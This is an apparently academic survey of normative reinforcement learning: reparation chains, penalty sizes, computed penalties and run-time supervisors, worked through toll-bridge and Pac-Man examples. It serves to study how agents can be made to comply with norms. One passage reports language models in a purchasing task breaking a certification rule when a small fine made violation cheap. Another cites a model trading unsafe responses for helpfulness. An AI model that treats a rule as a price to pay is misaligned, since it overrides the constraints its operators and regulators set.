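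The operator may also add less to ordinary deontic logic than its notation suggests. Lang (2020) showed in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* that a substantial fragment of the logic built around the operator can be translated into classical modal logic.

The 2006 chains have no deadlines, because Governatori and Rotolo apply them to a fixed set of facts. To turn a chain into an automaton, the designer has to give each remedy a due date. In the toll example, let c₁ be the fine, due before dusk (d₁), and let c₂ be a double fine, due before midnight (d₂). The automaton for a ⊗ c₁ ⊗ c₂ then has these main transitions:

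| State | Event | Next state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | Crosses without paying the toll | fine owed | p₁ |
| fine owed | Pays the fine before dusk | idle | 0 |
| fine owed | Dusk arrives | double fine owed | p₂ |
| double fine owed | Pays the double fine before midnight | idle | 0 |
| double fine owed | Midnight arrives | defaulted | p₃ |

A merchant that pays the toll incurs no penalty. One that pays the fine loses p₁, one that pays the double fine loses p₁ + p₂, and one that pays neither loses p₁ + p₂ + p₃. The chain therefore ranks these four outcomes, and a merchant that has missed the dusk deadline still has a reason to pay before midnight.

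An NRB needs a separate formula for each penalty:

- p₁: ◇(b ∧ ¬a)
- p₂: ◇(b ∧ ¬a ∧ (¬c₁ U d₁))
- p₃: ◇(b ∧ ¬a ∧ ((¬c₁ ∧ ¬d₁) U (d₁ ∧ (¬c₂ U d₂))))

The extra ¬d₁ in the third formula ties the double fine to the first dusk after the crossing. Without it, a merchant that paid the double fine on the first night would become liable again at the next dusk, because it never paid the original fine. Not counting their accepting states, the three automata have one, two and three states. That makes six combinations, but a merchant with one debt at a time can reach only three. If it can cross again while it owes the double fine, the automaton for p₃ needs another state for owing both fines.

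Some violations have alternative remedies. Governatori and Rotolo imagine that John has eaten a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another or apologise. Their language has no "or", so they approximate it with two chains that list the remedies in opposite orders. An automaton can represent the choice directly, with either action leading from "owed" to "idle". If John has to do both, each remedy must be a separate debt.

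### Contracts between two parties

The toll automaton penalises a merchant that tries to pay and finds the office closed. *Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2016) deals with this kind of case. It uses automata to describe contracts between two parties, and each state lists the obligations and permissions then in force. If one party must perform an action that needs the other's cooperation, the other must make the action possible, so a closed toll office would itself be in violation. A designer could apply this idea to the toll automaton by adding a transition from "owed" to "idle" when the office refuses payment.

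A basic contract automaton continues after a violation, so it can imitate a reparation. For example, if a passenger shows a ticket without identification, the automaton moves to a state where boarding is forbidden. But it does not mark this move as a violation, and it cannot distinguish between the passenger refusing to show identification and the airline giving no opportunity to show it.

Azzopardi and colleagues therefore add transitions that apply only after a violation. One version also records which clause a party violated. For example, if an airline refuses a passenger's hand luggage, it must send the bag as cargo. If it refuses the passenger's coat, the passenger may report the airline. If it refuses both, both consequences follow.

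Another version places a whole contract inside a single state, along with a second contract that starts if a party violates the first. For example, an airline that cancels a flight must book the passenger a hotel room, failing that provide a voucher, and failing that pay money. This is a compensation chain, and the nesting also shows where the reparation ends and the main contract resumes. Once the airline has paid, the passenger must hand over the hotel receipt and later check in for the new flight. If a party violates the last reparation in the chain, the automaton enters a sink state, and the contract gives no further guidance.

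Azzopardi and colleagues propose these automata for monitoring and enforcing contracts at run time and for finding conflicting clauses. They did not use them to train a learning agent. A designer could do so by penalizing the transitions that mark violations, since a contract with a fixed depth of nesting still has a finite number of states.

### Compensation in linear dynamic logic

Research on business processes tracks a pending repair differently. In 2014, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* proposed using linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) for compensation. LDLf adds regular expressions to LTLf, so it can describe any set of traces that a finite automaton can recognise. It can therefore express any bounded counter of debts, but not an unbounded one.

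The 2020 version, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, uses monitors with four verdicts. A constraint can be satisfied or violated at the current step, and each verdict can be temporary or permanent. In one example, a customer may not both collect a ticket and cancel the registration. A customer who does both must return the ticket. The monitor for this compensation gives these verdicts:

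| Customer's action | Verdict on the compensation |
|---|---|
| Pays, accepts the rules, cancels | Temporarily satisfied |
| Collects the ticket | Temporarily violated |
| Returns the ticket | Permanently satisfied |

The verdict "temporarily violated" corresponds to "owed" in the toll automaton. If the process ends with this verdict, the monitor classifies the trace as non-compliant, so a customer cannot escape the duty by stopping early.

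The last verdict is a problem for norms that an agent can break repeatedly. The compensation starts when the original constraint becomes permanently violated, which can happen only once. If the constraint is "always pay the toll" and the compensation is "eventually pay a fine", the first fine paid after the first violation satisfies the formula permanently. Later unpaid crossings don't change this, even though each one would return the toll automaton to "owed". The designer would have to restart the monitor after each repair, much as an NRB resets its automata.

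These monitors can detect in advance that an agent cannot meet all its duties. In the same booking process, a customer who pays must later collect the ticket, and one who cancels must not collect it. When a customer pays and then cancels, neither constraint is permanently violated on its own, but a monitor for the two together immediately reports a permanent violation. An NRB has a separate automaton for each norm, so it does not detect the conflict in advance. A learning agent can still learn about the conflict through its Q-values, because every path from that point leads to a penalty.

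The 2020 article describes software for ProM, a toolkit for analysing business processes. The software lets users weight each constraint and follow a score for how well a running process complies. This scoring resembles a set of penalties, but the software does not train an agent. The original restraining bolt could train one, because it accepts LDLf formulas as well as LTLf ones.

### Ordered preferences over histories

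Governatori and Rotolo left degrees of violation to future work, and planning researchers have since developed them. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) combines LTLf with "ordered disjunction", an operator much like ⊗ that means "the first goal if possible, otherwise the second".

A history that satisfies the first goal has degree 1, and one that satisfies only the second has degree 2. With n goals in order, a history of degree k has a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1), and a history that satisfies none scores 1. In the toll example, the first goal is never to cross without paying, and the second is to pay a fine in time after every unpaid crossing. A merchant that always pays the toll scores 1/3, one that leaves some tolls unpaid but pays every fine in time scores 2/3, and one that defaults on a fine scores 1.

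Li and colleagues translate the goals into a weighted automaton and combine it with the MDP. The agent receives all its reward at the end of the trace, when it chooses a special action that stops the run. Stopping before dusk therefore does not hide a missed repair, as long as the second goal requires the repair before the trace ends.

In a test on an 8 × 8 grid, a robot moved as intended with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise slipped. Its preferred goal was to reach one region, and its second was to reach either of two others. From most starting squares, it was more likely to reach its preferred region than a robot whose plan treated all three regions alike. Computing a plan took at most 0.1 seconds, but the planner needed the transition probabilities in advance. The combined MDP has an ordinary reward function, so a learning agent could use it in principle, although the agent would get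 no feedback until the end of each episode.

For repeated violations, the method has the same weakness as other verdicts on whole histories. After one unpaid crossing, the best score the merchant can get is 2/3, and it can keep that score no matter how often it crosses again, as long as it pays its fines.

Combining several norms can also leave the agent without guidance. Li and colleagues describe an operator that ranks norms by priority, but a history that fails every option for even one norm gets the worst score for the whole set. A merchant that has defaulted on one debt then has no reason to pay another. In one of their tests, an added obstacle made part of the task impossible from the upper left corner of the grid, and every starting square there had a value of zero. Giving each norm a last option that is always true would avoid this, because a default would then lower the score without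 making the other norms irrelevant.

Claßen and Delgrande rank an agent's reachable situations by how well they fit its contrary-to-duty rules, including rules about earlier or later actions, and use the ranking to guide a planner. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) allows a partial order over goals, so a designer does not have to rank every pair of them. A partial order would suit John's choice between buying a cake and apologising.

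A ranking alone does not determine what an agent should do when outcomes are uncertain. Li and colleagues minimise the expected score, and their scores are evenly spaced. A merchant with an even chance of full compliance or default therefore has an expected score of (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, the same as one that is certain to break the norm and repair it. Many designers would want the merchant to avoid the gamble if a default does serious harm. With separate penalties, the designer can make a default much worse than a repaired violation, but then has to choose the size of each penalty.

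## How large the penalties must be

Two inequalities determine how large the penalties have to be. Suppose that crossing the toll bridge without paying saves the merchant a toll of 30 points, and that the fine it then owes costs 20. Let G be the gain from the violation, c the cost of the repair, p₁ the penalty for the violation and p₂ the penalty for skipping the repair. Compared with complying, which is worth 0, the merchant has two other options:

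- Violating and repairing is worth G − p₁ − c.
- Violating and skipping the repair is worth G − p₁ − p₂.

Once the merchant has crossed, it pays the fine only if p₂ > c (the repair condition). If this condition holds, the merchant's best way of breaking the norm is to cross and then pay the fine, so it complies only if p₁ + c > G (the deterrence condition). In the example, p₂ must exceed 20 and p₁ must exceed 10. The table shows the merchant's total for some choices, ignoring discounting.

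| p₁ | p₂ | Pays the toll | Crosses, pays the fine | Crosses, never pays | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | −30 | −35 | −40 | Pays the toll |
| 5 | 25 | −30 | −25 | −30 | Crosses, pays the fine |
| 15 | 10 | −30 | −35 | −25 | Crosses, never pays |
| 25 | 10 | −30 | −45 | −35 | Pays the toll |

In the second row, raising p₂ from 25 to 1,000 would change nothing, because a merchant that pays the fine never incurs p₂. A harsh penalty for skipping the repair therefore can't make up for a weak penalty for the violation.

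In the last row, p₂ is too small, even though the merchant pays the toll. If something forces the merchant to cross without paying, it loses 10 points by skipping the fine and 20 by paying it, so it skips the fine. A designer who only watched the merchant when it could pay the toll would never discover this.

### When the norm becomes a fee

If only the deterrence condition fails, the merchant breaks the norm whenever that is convenient and makes amends each time, treating amends as an alternative to compliance. Neufeld's "compensatory" reading of a secondary obligation allows this conduct, but the "sub-ideal" reading rules it out.

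Lawyers and economists draw a similar distinction between sanctions and prices. Living Economics defines a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden and a price as a cost for doing what is permitted. It compares fines for illegal parking, which many people see as the price of a convenience, with fines for drunk driving. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, traces the distinction to the law professor Robert Cooter in 1985. A price makes wrongdoers pay for the harm they cause. That suits an activity like pollution, which De Geest considers desirable unless its costs exceed its benefits.

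On this view, it can be fine for the merchant to treat the toll rule as a fee. If it is carrying urgent medicine and has no time to stop at the toll booth, crossing now and paying later may be the best outcome for everyone. But p₁ is only a number in the merchant's reward function, and nobody receives it. With penalties of 5 and 25, the merchant behaves as if crossing meant losing 25 points, while the bridge's owner loses a toll of 30 and gets a fine of 20. So if the fee is meant to cover the harm, the repair alone must be large enough to do so.

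Moral duties are harder to treat this way. If the penalty for murder is finite, a large enough gain would make murder worthwhile. In a game with a maximum score, the designer can set p₁ above anything the agent could gain, and the agent then behaves as if the act were not an option. In an open-ended environment, nobody knows the maximum gain, so the designer can't be sure that any particular penalty is enough.

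Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a related objection to the use of fixed penalties throughout deep learning. A fixed penalty lets the model trade a requirement for performance, and developers can relax the requirement by lowering the penalty, which looks like routine tuning. In one of their examples, developers require a language model to give no unsafe responses, but it gives a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful.

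There is also evidence that language models can treat a stated fine as a price. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, and the cheapest certified one charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the requirement without a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% with a likely fine of $7,200. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine, while five of the models stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but these two drops are too large to be noise.

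An agent trained with an NRB should not show this effect. The language models followed the rule before anyone mentioned money, so the fine could weaken their existing compliance. A Q-learning merchant has no reason to respect a norm apart from the penalty, so a penalty that is too small leaves its behaviour roughly unchanged. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts John Austin's account of law, which rests on sanctions, with H. L. A. Hart's, in which people can accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. An agent of Hart's kind would be disposed to comply even without sanctions. NRBs produce agents of Austin's kind, so their compliance depends on setting the penalties correctly.

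### Debts that fall due later

Discounting changes both conditions. Suppose the merchant passes the toll office 20 steps before dusk and won't pass it again. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 100-point penalty for defaulting, due in 20 steps, is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰ now, or about 12 points. The fine costs 20 points now, so the merchant walks past without paying, even though the penalty is five times the fine.

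If the last chance to pay comes k steps before the deadline, the repair condition becomes p₂ > c/γᵏ, so the required penalty depends heavily on the discount factor γ.

| Discount factor | Present weight of 100 points due in 20 steps | Smallest p₂ for a repair that costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 165 |
| 0.95 | 35.8 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 25 |

The required penalty depends on the merchant's last chance to pay the fine. If the merchant passes the office again one step before dusk, a penalty of 100 is more than enough, because its discounted value at that point is 90 and the fine still costs 20. But the merchant then has a reason to wait until that last step, since a later payment is also discounted. This delay is harmless in a predictable world, but if the office sometimes closes early, the merchant will sometimes default.

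The deterrence condition also gets harder to meet. When the merchant decides whether to cross, a 20-point fine that it expects to pay 19 steps later counts for only 20 × 0.9¹⁹, or 2.7 points. The toll it saves is still worth 30, so p₁ has to exceed 27.3 instead of 10. Reparations due much later therefore do little to deter an agent with a low discount factor, and almost all of the deterrence has to come from the penalty on the violation.

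The designer could penalise the merchant for every step it spends in "owed". At 3 points per step and a discount factor of 0.9, 20 steps of debt bring a discounted penalty of about 26 points, so the merchant does better by paying the fine at once. However, this also penalises the merchant for owing money while the norm still allows it. The designer has in effect replaced "pay by dusk" with "pay as soon as possible", which may or may not serve the norm's purpose.

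A late penalty is also harder to learn from. When some Pac-Man agents that learned from images failed to train well, Neufeld and colleagues blamed the long gap between an agent's choice and the penalty for it.

### Computing the smallest penalties

Penalties can be too large. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that large penalty coefficients can make training noisier and behaviour overly conservative. When norms conflict, an enormous penalty for breaking a minor norm can also lead the agent to break an important one instead.

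In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial and error with a calculation. Their ordered normative restraining bolt (ONRB) consists of a violation specification for each norm and a ranking of the norms by priority. It contains no penalties, because an algorithm works them out before training, in four steps:

1. Treat each norm as a separate objective. Its reward is −1 whenever the agent violates the norm and 0 otherwise, and the task reward is one more objective. Each policy then has a list of values, made up of its expected discounted number of violations of each norm and its expected task reward.
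2. Find the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights, where the task has a weight of 1 and each norm has a positive weight. These policies form what Neufeld and colleagues call the partial convex hull. Any policy outside it would never be the best choice, whatever the penalties.
3. Select the target policy from the hull. It has the fewest discounted violations of the top-ranked norm and, among the policies that tie on that, the fewest of the next norm, and so on, with the task last.
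4. Find the smallest weights that make the target policy the best one. These weights are the penalties.

The last step is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities. With a penalty rᵢ for each norm, the program is

minimise r₁ + … + rₙ, subject to w · V*(s) ≥ w · V(s) + ε

where w is the list of weights (r₁, …, rₙ, 1), V*(s) is the target policy's list of values from state s, and V(s) is that of another policy in the hull. The small positive number ε is a margin that prevents ties. The inequality has to hold for every other policy in the hull and every state s.

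The toll bridge shows what the program does. With no discounting, the merchant has three sensible policies:

| Policy | Unpaid crossings | Missed fines | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the toll | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Crosses, pays the fine | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Crosses, never pays | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The target policy is to pay the toll. It must beat crossing and paying the fine by at least 1 point, which requires r₁ ≥ 11, and must beat crossing without ever paying by the same margin, which requires r₁ + r₂ ≥ 31. From "owed", where the merchant has already crossed, paying the fine must beat defaulting by at least 1 point, which requires r₂ ≥ 21. The smallest penalties that meet all three requirements are r₁ = 11 and r₂ = 21. Apart from the margin, these requirements are the repair and deterrence conditions, which the algorithm found without anyone having to derive them.

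### A shortcut that can lose the secondary duty

Neufeld and colleagues point out that in practice the program only needs the inequalities for states in which the agent can start, which makes it much smaller. Their implementation uses only the merchant's starting state.

For the toll bridge, the shortcut removes the inequality for "owed", since the merchant never starts there. The remaining inequalities are r₁ ≥ 11 and r₁ + r₂ ≥ 31. The smallest total is now 31, and many pairs reach it, including r₁ = 26 and r₂ = 5. With these penalties the merchant pays the toll, as it should. But if it is ever in debt, it defaults, because paying the fine costs 20 and the penalty for defaulting is 5.

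The shortcut is harmless for states that the target policy can reach, because the value at the start already takes them into account. If the model of the environment includes the chance that the merchant might be pushed across the bridge, the program has to find a penalty that makes the merchant pay afterwards. Only violations that the model treats as impossible under the target policy are left unprotected. These include violations caused by an error in the model or by someone else temporarily taking control, when a secondary obligation would be useful. A designer can easily restore the protection by adding "owed" to the list of starting states.

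The pacifist merchant doesn't have this problem because it can't avoid the first dangerous area. Under its target policy, it breaks the prohibition on every journey, so the value at the start depends on what it does during the attack.

### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove four results, two of which concern norms that don't conflict. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy does better on any of the norms. Such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, and it exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. The toll bridge meets this condition, because paying the toll is best for both norms and paying the fine is best once the merchant owes it.

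The other two results cover conflicting norms. A policy that respects the ranking always exists, and any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties respects it.

These guarantees apply to optimal policies. Q-learning approaches an optimal policy only with enough training, and the smallest sufficient penalties leave little room for error. If the target policy is ahead by 0.1 points and the merchant's estimates are off by 1 point, it can easily settle on the wrong policy. Raising all the penalties a little would help when norms don't conflict, but when they do, raising the wrong one can reverse the ranking.

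The theorems discount later violations, so violating the norms "as little as possible", as a plain-language summary of the work puts it, does not always mean violating them the fewest times. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations 20 and 21 steps from now count as 0.23 together. An agent that has to choose between these will take the two later violations. For secondary obligations, an agent that is optimal in this sense can therefore put off a default rather than prevent one.

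Treating each norm as an objective also lets a designer switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. Neufeld and colleagues tested a merchant that was forbidden to extract wood, with a computed penalty of 88.1, and that after 15 steps gained permission to extract one piece. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and took no more after that. Switching off a primary obligation needs more care if it has a secondary one. If the town suspends the toll for a holiday and the designer sets only r₁ to zero, the automaton for the fine still registers each crossing as a debt, and the merchant keeps paying fines for something it is allowed to do.

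### The merchant's penalties

For the pacifist norms, the 2025 calculation gives penalties of 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for not unloading during an attack. The corresponding penalties set by hand were 5 and 120. The trained merchant behaves the same way with the calculated penalties as it did with the hand-set ones.

The same prohibition on danger needed a penalty of 57.5 in a different set of norms. There the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid danger. The penalty for missing the sunset deadline was 15.5. The merchant again went through the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although this time nothing compelled it to move toward the market.

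The deterrence condition suggests why the same prohibition needs almost twenty times the penalty in the sunset case as in the pacifist case. In the sunset case, the merchant may fight its way through the second area and keep everything it carries, so the penalty alone has to outweigh the extra resources. In the pacifist case, it would also have to give up its goods there. That loss is the cost of repair, c, and if c is nearly as large as the gain, p₁ only has to cover the difference. The duty to unload would then be the main thing keeping the merchant out of danger.

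This is an interpretation, since Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss the difference. The two cases also differ in other ways: one has a deadline, the other compels the merchant to keep moving, and the pacifist merchant has already given up its ore when it reaches the second area. Computing the penalty for the prohibition alone, with the merchant compelled to move as in the pacifist case, would show how much the duty to unload contributes. If the interpretation is right, a secondary duty that loses the merchant less reward, such as apologising to the bandits, would require a much larger penalty for entering.

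The sunset case also shows that a penalty's size is a poor indicator of a norm's importance. The top-ranked norm has a penalty of 15.5 and the lower-ranked one has 57.5, probably because the merchant already wants to reach the market to sell its goods, whereas avoiding danger means giving up resources. Someone who thought 57.5 looked low and raised it to 500 could end up with a merchant that stays at home and misses the deadline, because the penalty for going through even one dangerous area would be too high.

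### The cost of the calculation

Computing the two penalties for the sunset case took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The other calculations ran on a machine with 16 GB. These problems have only two norms and a grid small enough to show in a figure.

The calculation can be slow because the convex hull, in the worst case, contains a separate policy for every way of assigning actions to states. With four actions and ten states, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million policies. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, so an obligation to make a repair that lasts for many steps can make the calculation much harder. Restricting the calculation to states the agent can reach helps in practice.

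The algorithm for finding the hull is a version of value iteration, which uses the probability of each transition. The designer therefore needs a model of the environment to compute the penalties, even though the agent can then learn without one. If nobody can model the environment, the designer must choose the penalties by hand or search for them.

### The car that stays in the garage

A strict ranking can give absurd results when every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. The car might have an accident whenever it leaves the garage and can't have one if it stays parked, so under a strict ranking it never leaves, however small the risk.

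Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and one trip in a million ends in a collision. The car stays parked only if the penalty for a collision exceeds 10 million points, so strict priority requires a penalty that large. If the roads become ten times safer, the penalty must be ten times larger.

Secondary obligations make this worse. A car that has injured a pedestrian may have a duty to drive them to hospital, but driving risks another collision. If avoiding collisions has strict priority over helping, the car stays where it is.

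Neufeld and colleagues therefore propose "approximately ideal policies", which the designer defines with a score for overall behaviour. The score they use is

(task reward ÷ maximum task reward) + Σ b^w(i) × fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids, and w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can have the same rank. The base b controls how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, each rank counts ten times as much as the one below it, so a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. A large enough b restores the strict ranking.

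An optimiser searched for penalties that produce a high score, choosing each new set based on the results so far. For each set of norms in Pac-Man, it tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. Each combination was tested by training five policies and running each for 1,000 games. This method needs no model of the environment and no convex hull, but it takes about 2,500 core-hours for each set of norms, because training each of the 500 policies for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. For the merchant, the search found different penalties from the 2025 calculation but the same policy, as expected, because the calculation looks for the smallest penalties and many larger ones work equally well.

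Choosing b is a moral judgement, because it sets how much risk of a violation the task reward can justify. Suppose the car has a single norm of rank 1, and earns the full task reward for completing a trip and none for staying parked. The parked car scores b. A car that drives and collides on a fraction q of its trips scores 1 + b(1 − q), which is higher whenever q is less than 1/b. With b = 10, a car that crashes on one trip in twenty scores higher than a car that stays in the garage. To rule out anything riskier than one crash in a million trips, b would have to be a million. Neufeld and colleagues chose 10 for Pac-Man, where little is at stake. For one set of conflicting norms, they found that raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher-priority norm but led to many more violations of the lower-priority one.

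The search shares a weakness with the shortcut in the linear program. It scores penalties on the games the agent plays, so a secondary obligation affects the score only if the agent breaks the primary one. If a merchant skips the toll on one journey in a thousand, 5,000 test journeys contain about five debts, which is weak evidence of whether p₂ is large enough. Starting some test journeys with the merchant already in debt would fix this.

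Tulcan handles strictness differently, with a value-based version of the ONRB that permits a violation when the values behind the norms justify it. A merchant could then be justified in crossing without paying if it did so to save a life, but not to save money.

### Setting a limit on violations

The designer could also specify how many violations are acceptable and let training find the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this for any requirement that is not negotiable. In the Lagrangian method, which they use as their main illustration, the penalty λ changes during training:

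λ ← max(0, λ + η (violations − limit))

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is well below it. The step size η affects how well training goes but not what counts as success. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from a different area, training a neural network to use only half of its connections. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one.

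A limit can also specify behaviour that no fixed penalty produces. Suppose the merchant can earn nothing with no violations, 40 points with one, or 100 points with two. One violation is better than none only if the penalty is below 40, and better than two only if the penalty is above 60. No penalty meets both conditions, so the merchant always commits either none or two. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a small continuous problem, where the Lagrangian method found the right solution after they damped its updates. However, a limit that averages one violation per journey would still let the merchant commit none on half its journeys and two on the rest.

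The designer has to know how many violations of a norm are unavoidable before setting a limit on them. The pacifist merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area, so a limit of zero for that norm is impossible to meet, and λ would rise for as long as training continued. For the secondary obligation to pay a fine, the limit has to apply to the share of fines the merchant misses, because a limit on the total is too weak. A merchant that skips the toll on one journey in a hundred satisfies "at most one missed fine per hundred journeys" even if it never pays a fine.

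## Supervisors that filter actions at run time

A normative supervisor is a separate module that checks the agent's options at every step and removes those that break a norm. The agent then chooses from the rest. This method uses no penalties, which have to be the right size because the agent weighs them against its other rewards. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the idea in 2021. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in more depth and tests it on Pac-Man.

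A shield also removes actions, but its designer computes it in advance from a temporal-logic formula, whereas the supervisor reasons about the norms themselves while the agent acts.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the merchant has left the first dangerous area and reaches a fork. Bandits wait on a rich square to the east, and the path south is safe. The supervisor uses the rules below, which follow the version of the pacifist norms that Neufeld wrote for it in 2023.

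| If | Then | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | The merchant ought not to be in danger | Norm |
| It ought not to be in danger | It ought not to enter danger | Norm |
| It is in danger and under attack | It ought to negotiate | Norm |
| Danger lies to the east and it moves east | It enters danger | Definition |
| It is under attack and unloads | It negotiates | Definition |
| (always) | It does not enter danger | Default |

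The other three directions have matching definitions. The second norm is included because the supervisor can only restrict actions, whereas being in danger is a state whose label appears only after the merchant has moved.

The decision takes four steps:

1. The supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts. Here it adds "danger lies to the east". The labels at_danger and attacked are missing, so it also adds "not in danger" and "not under attack".
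2. It takes the available actions one at a time. For each, it adds the action to the facts and passes everything to the theorem prover SPINdle, which derives the obligations in force and any further facts.
3. It looks for obligations that SPINdle has derived without also deriving that the merchant meets them. Each of these is a violation, and the supervisor removes any action that has one.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

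When SPINdle evaluates moving east, it derives that the merchant ought not to enter danger and that it does enter danger, so the supervisor removes that action. When it evaluates moving south, it derives the same obligation, but the default adds that the merchant does not enter danger, so the supervisor keeps that action. If the Q-values are 80 for east and 60 for south, the merchant goes south.

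The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic. The third norm is written as at_danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate, where ⇒ marks a rule that can have exceptions and O marks its conclusion as an obligation. The default in the last row can also have exceptions, and the definition of entering danger overrides it whenever the merchant moves east. When two rules with opposite conclusions both apply, SPINdle derives neither conclusion unless the designer has given one of the rules priority.

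Priorities are useful for exceptions. A rule that obliges a merchant carrying urgent medicine to enter danger could take priority over the norm against entering, which would then lapse while the medicine is on board. The duty to negotiate needs no priority, because negotiating is not the logical opposite of staying out of danger, so SPINdle can derive both obligations at once.

### When every action breaks a norm

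When the merchant is in the first dangerous area with ore in its bags and bandits attacking, SPINdle derives the same two obligations whichever action the supervisor tries: the merchant ought not to be in danger, and it ought to negotiate.

| Action | Not being in danger | Negotiating | Obligations unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Unmet | Unmet | 2 |
| Try to escape | Unmet | Unmet | 2 |
| Unload | Unmet | Met | 1 |

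Every action violates a norm, so step 3 would leave the merchant with nothing to do. In such a normative deadlock, the supervisor keeps the actions with the fewest unmet obligations, which here means only unloading.

In the earlier Q-value example, the merchant unloaded only when the penalty exceeded 100 points. The supervisor takes fighting off the list, so the merchant unloads no matter how much fighting would earn.

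The prohibition on being in danger adds one to every row of the table, so it doesn't affect the choice, which the duty to negotiate decides. That duty is in force because its condition depends only on the current situation, and the supervisor rebuilds its list of facts at every step. The supervisor has no automaton, so there is no rejecting sink to end its guidance, and the norm against entering danger still applies at the next fork.

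In Neufeld's run, the merchant had no way to avoid the first area, so it entered, unloaded during the attack, and later took the safe path around the second. As with the NRB, the evidence is one path on a deterministic map. But this result depends less on the map than the NRB's does, because nobody had to tune a penalty to it.

### The faster version and its Pac-Man tests

The Pac-Man experiments used an earlier version of the supervisor, which normally runs SPINdle only once per step. It removes every action that SPINdle proves to be forbidden. If this removes all of them, it runs SPINdle again for each action, assuming that the action is obligatory, which defeats any rule that forbids it. An action's score is the number of rules that SPINdle applies minus the number that end up defeated, and the supervisor keeps the highest-scoring actions. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the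 principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others, which the 7th-century philosopher Kumārila discussed as a way to resolve conflicts between the commands of the Vedas.

This version is faster but can express less. It recognises a violation only if SPINdle can prove that the specific action is forbidden, which is a problem when a duty can be met in several ways. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a merchant that can negotiate either by unloading or by singing. The faster version would have to split the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing. The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each duty would forbid what the other requires. The later version avoids this by checking whether the merchant negotiates by either means. Neufeld also proved that the later version's fallback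 always keeps the actions with the fewest violations, but could not prove this in general for the earlier one.

In the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 squares with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per move. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The agent trained for 250 games, and Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 test games under each set of norms.

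| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Never eat a ghost | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Never eat a ghost, but the first violation ends the ban | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
| Never eat a ghost, but a violation ends the ban for ghosts of that colour | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 |

The plain ban prevented nearly all the ghost-eating without reducing the number of games won. When Pac-Man still ate a ghost, it was almost always because he was caught in a corridor between two scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this position and a dead end blocked by a single ghost are the only kinds of deadlock possible under the ban.

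Neufeld and colleagues used one of these deadlocks to test a contrary-to-duty obligation. They added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. This rule has the same form as Forrester's gentle murder. The supervisor saves a description of every deadlock, so they could run the fallback on a saved one with and without the new rule.

In the saved state, one scared ghost was directly to the east and the other was around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go west, go east or stop. The supervisor treats any action that could lead to eating a ghost as if it did, so all three broke the ban. Without the new rule, the supervisor returned all three as equally bad. When the rule was added, going west or east broke a second norm, and the supervisor returned only "stop".

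The experiment tested the rule only in that state, where it cut three actions to one. Because the reasoning is deterministic, this is enough to show that the rule works there. Neufeld and colleagues ran no games with the rule in place, so they did not measure how often Pac-Man obeyed it. At the rate in the table, the rule would have applied about 43 times in 1,000 games. As in the 2026 Pac-Man experiments, the duty is also easy to fulfil, since Pac-Man can always stop.

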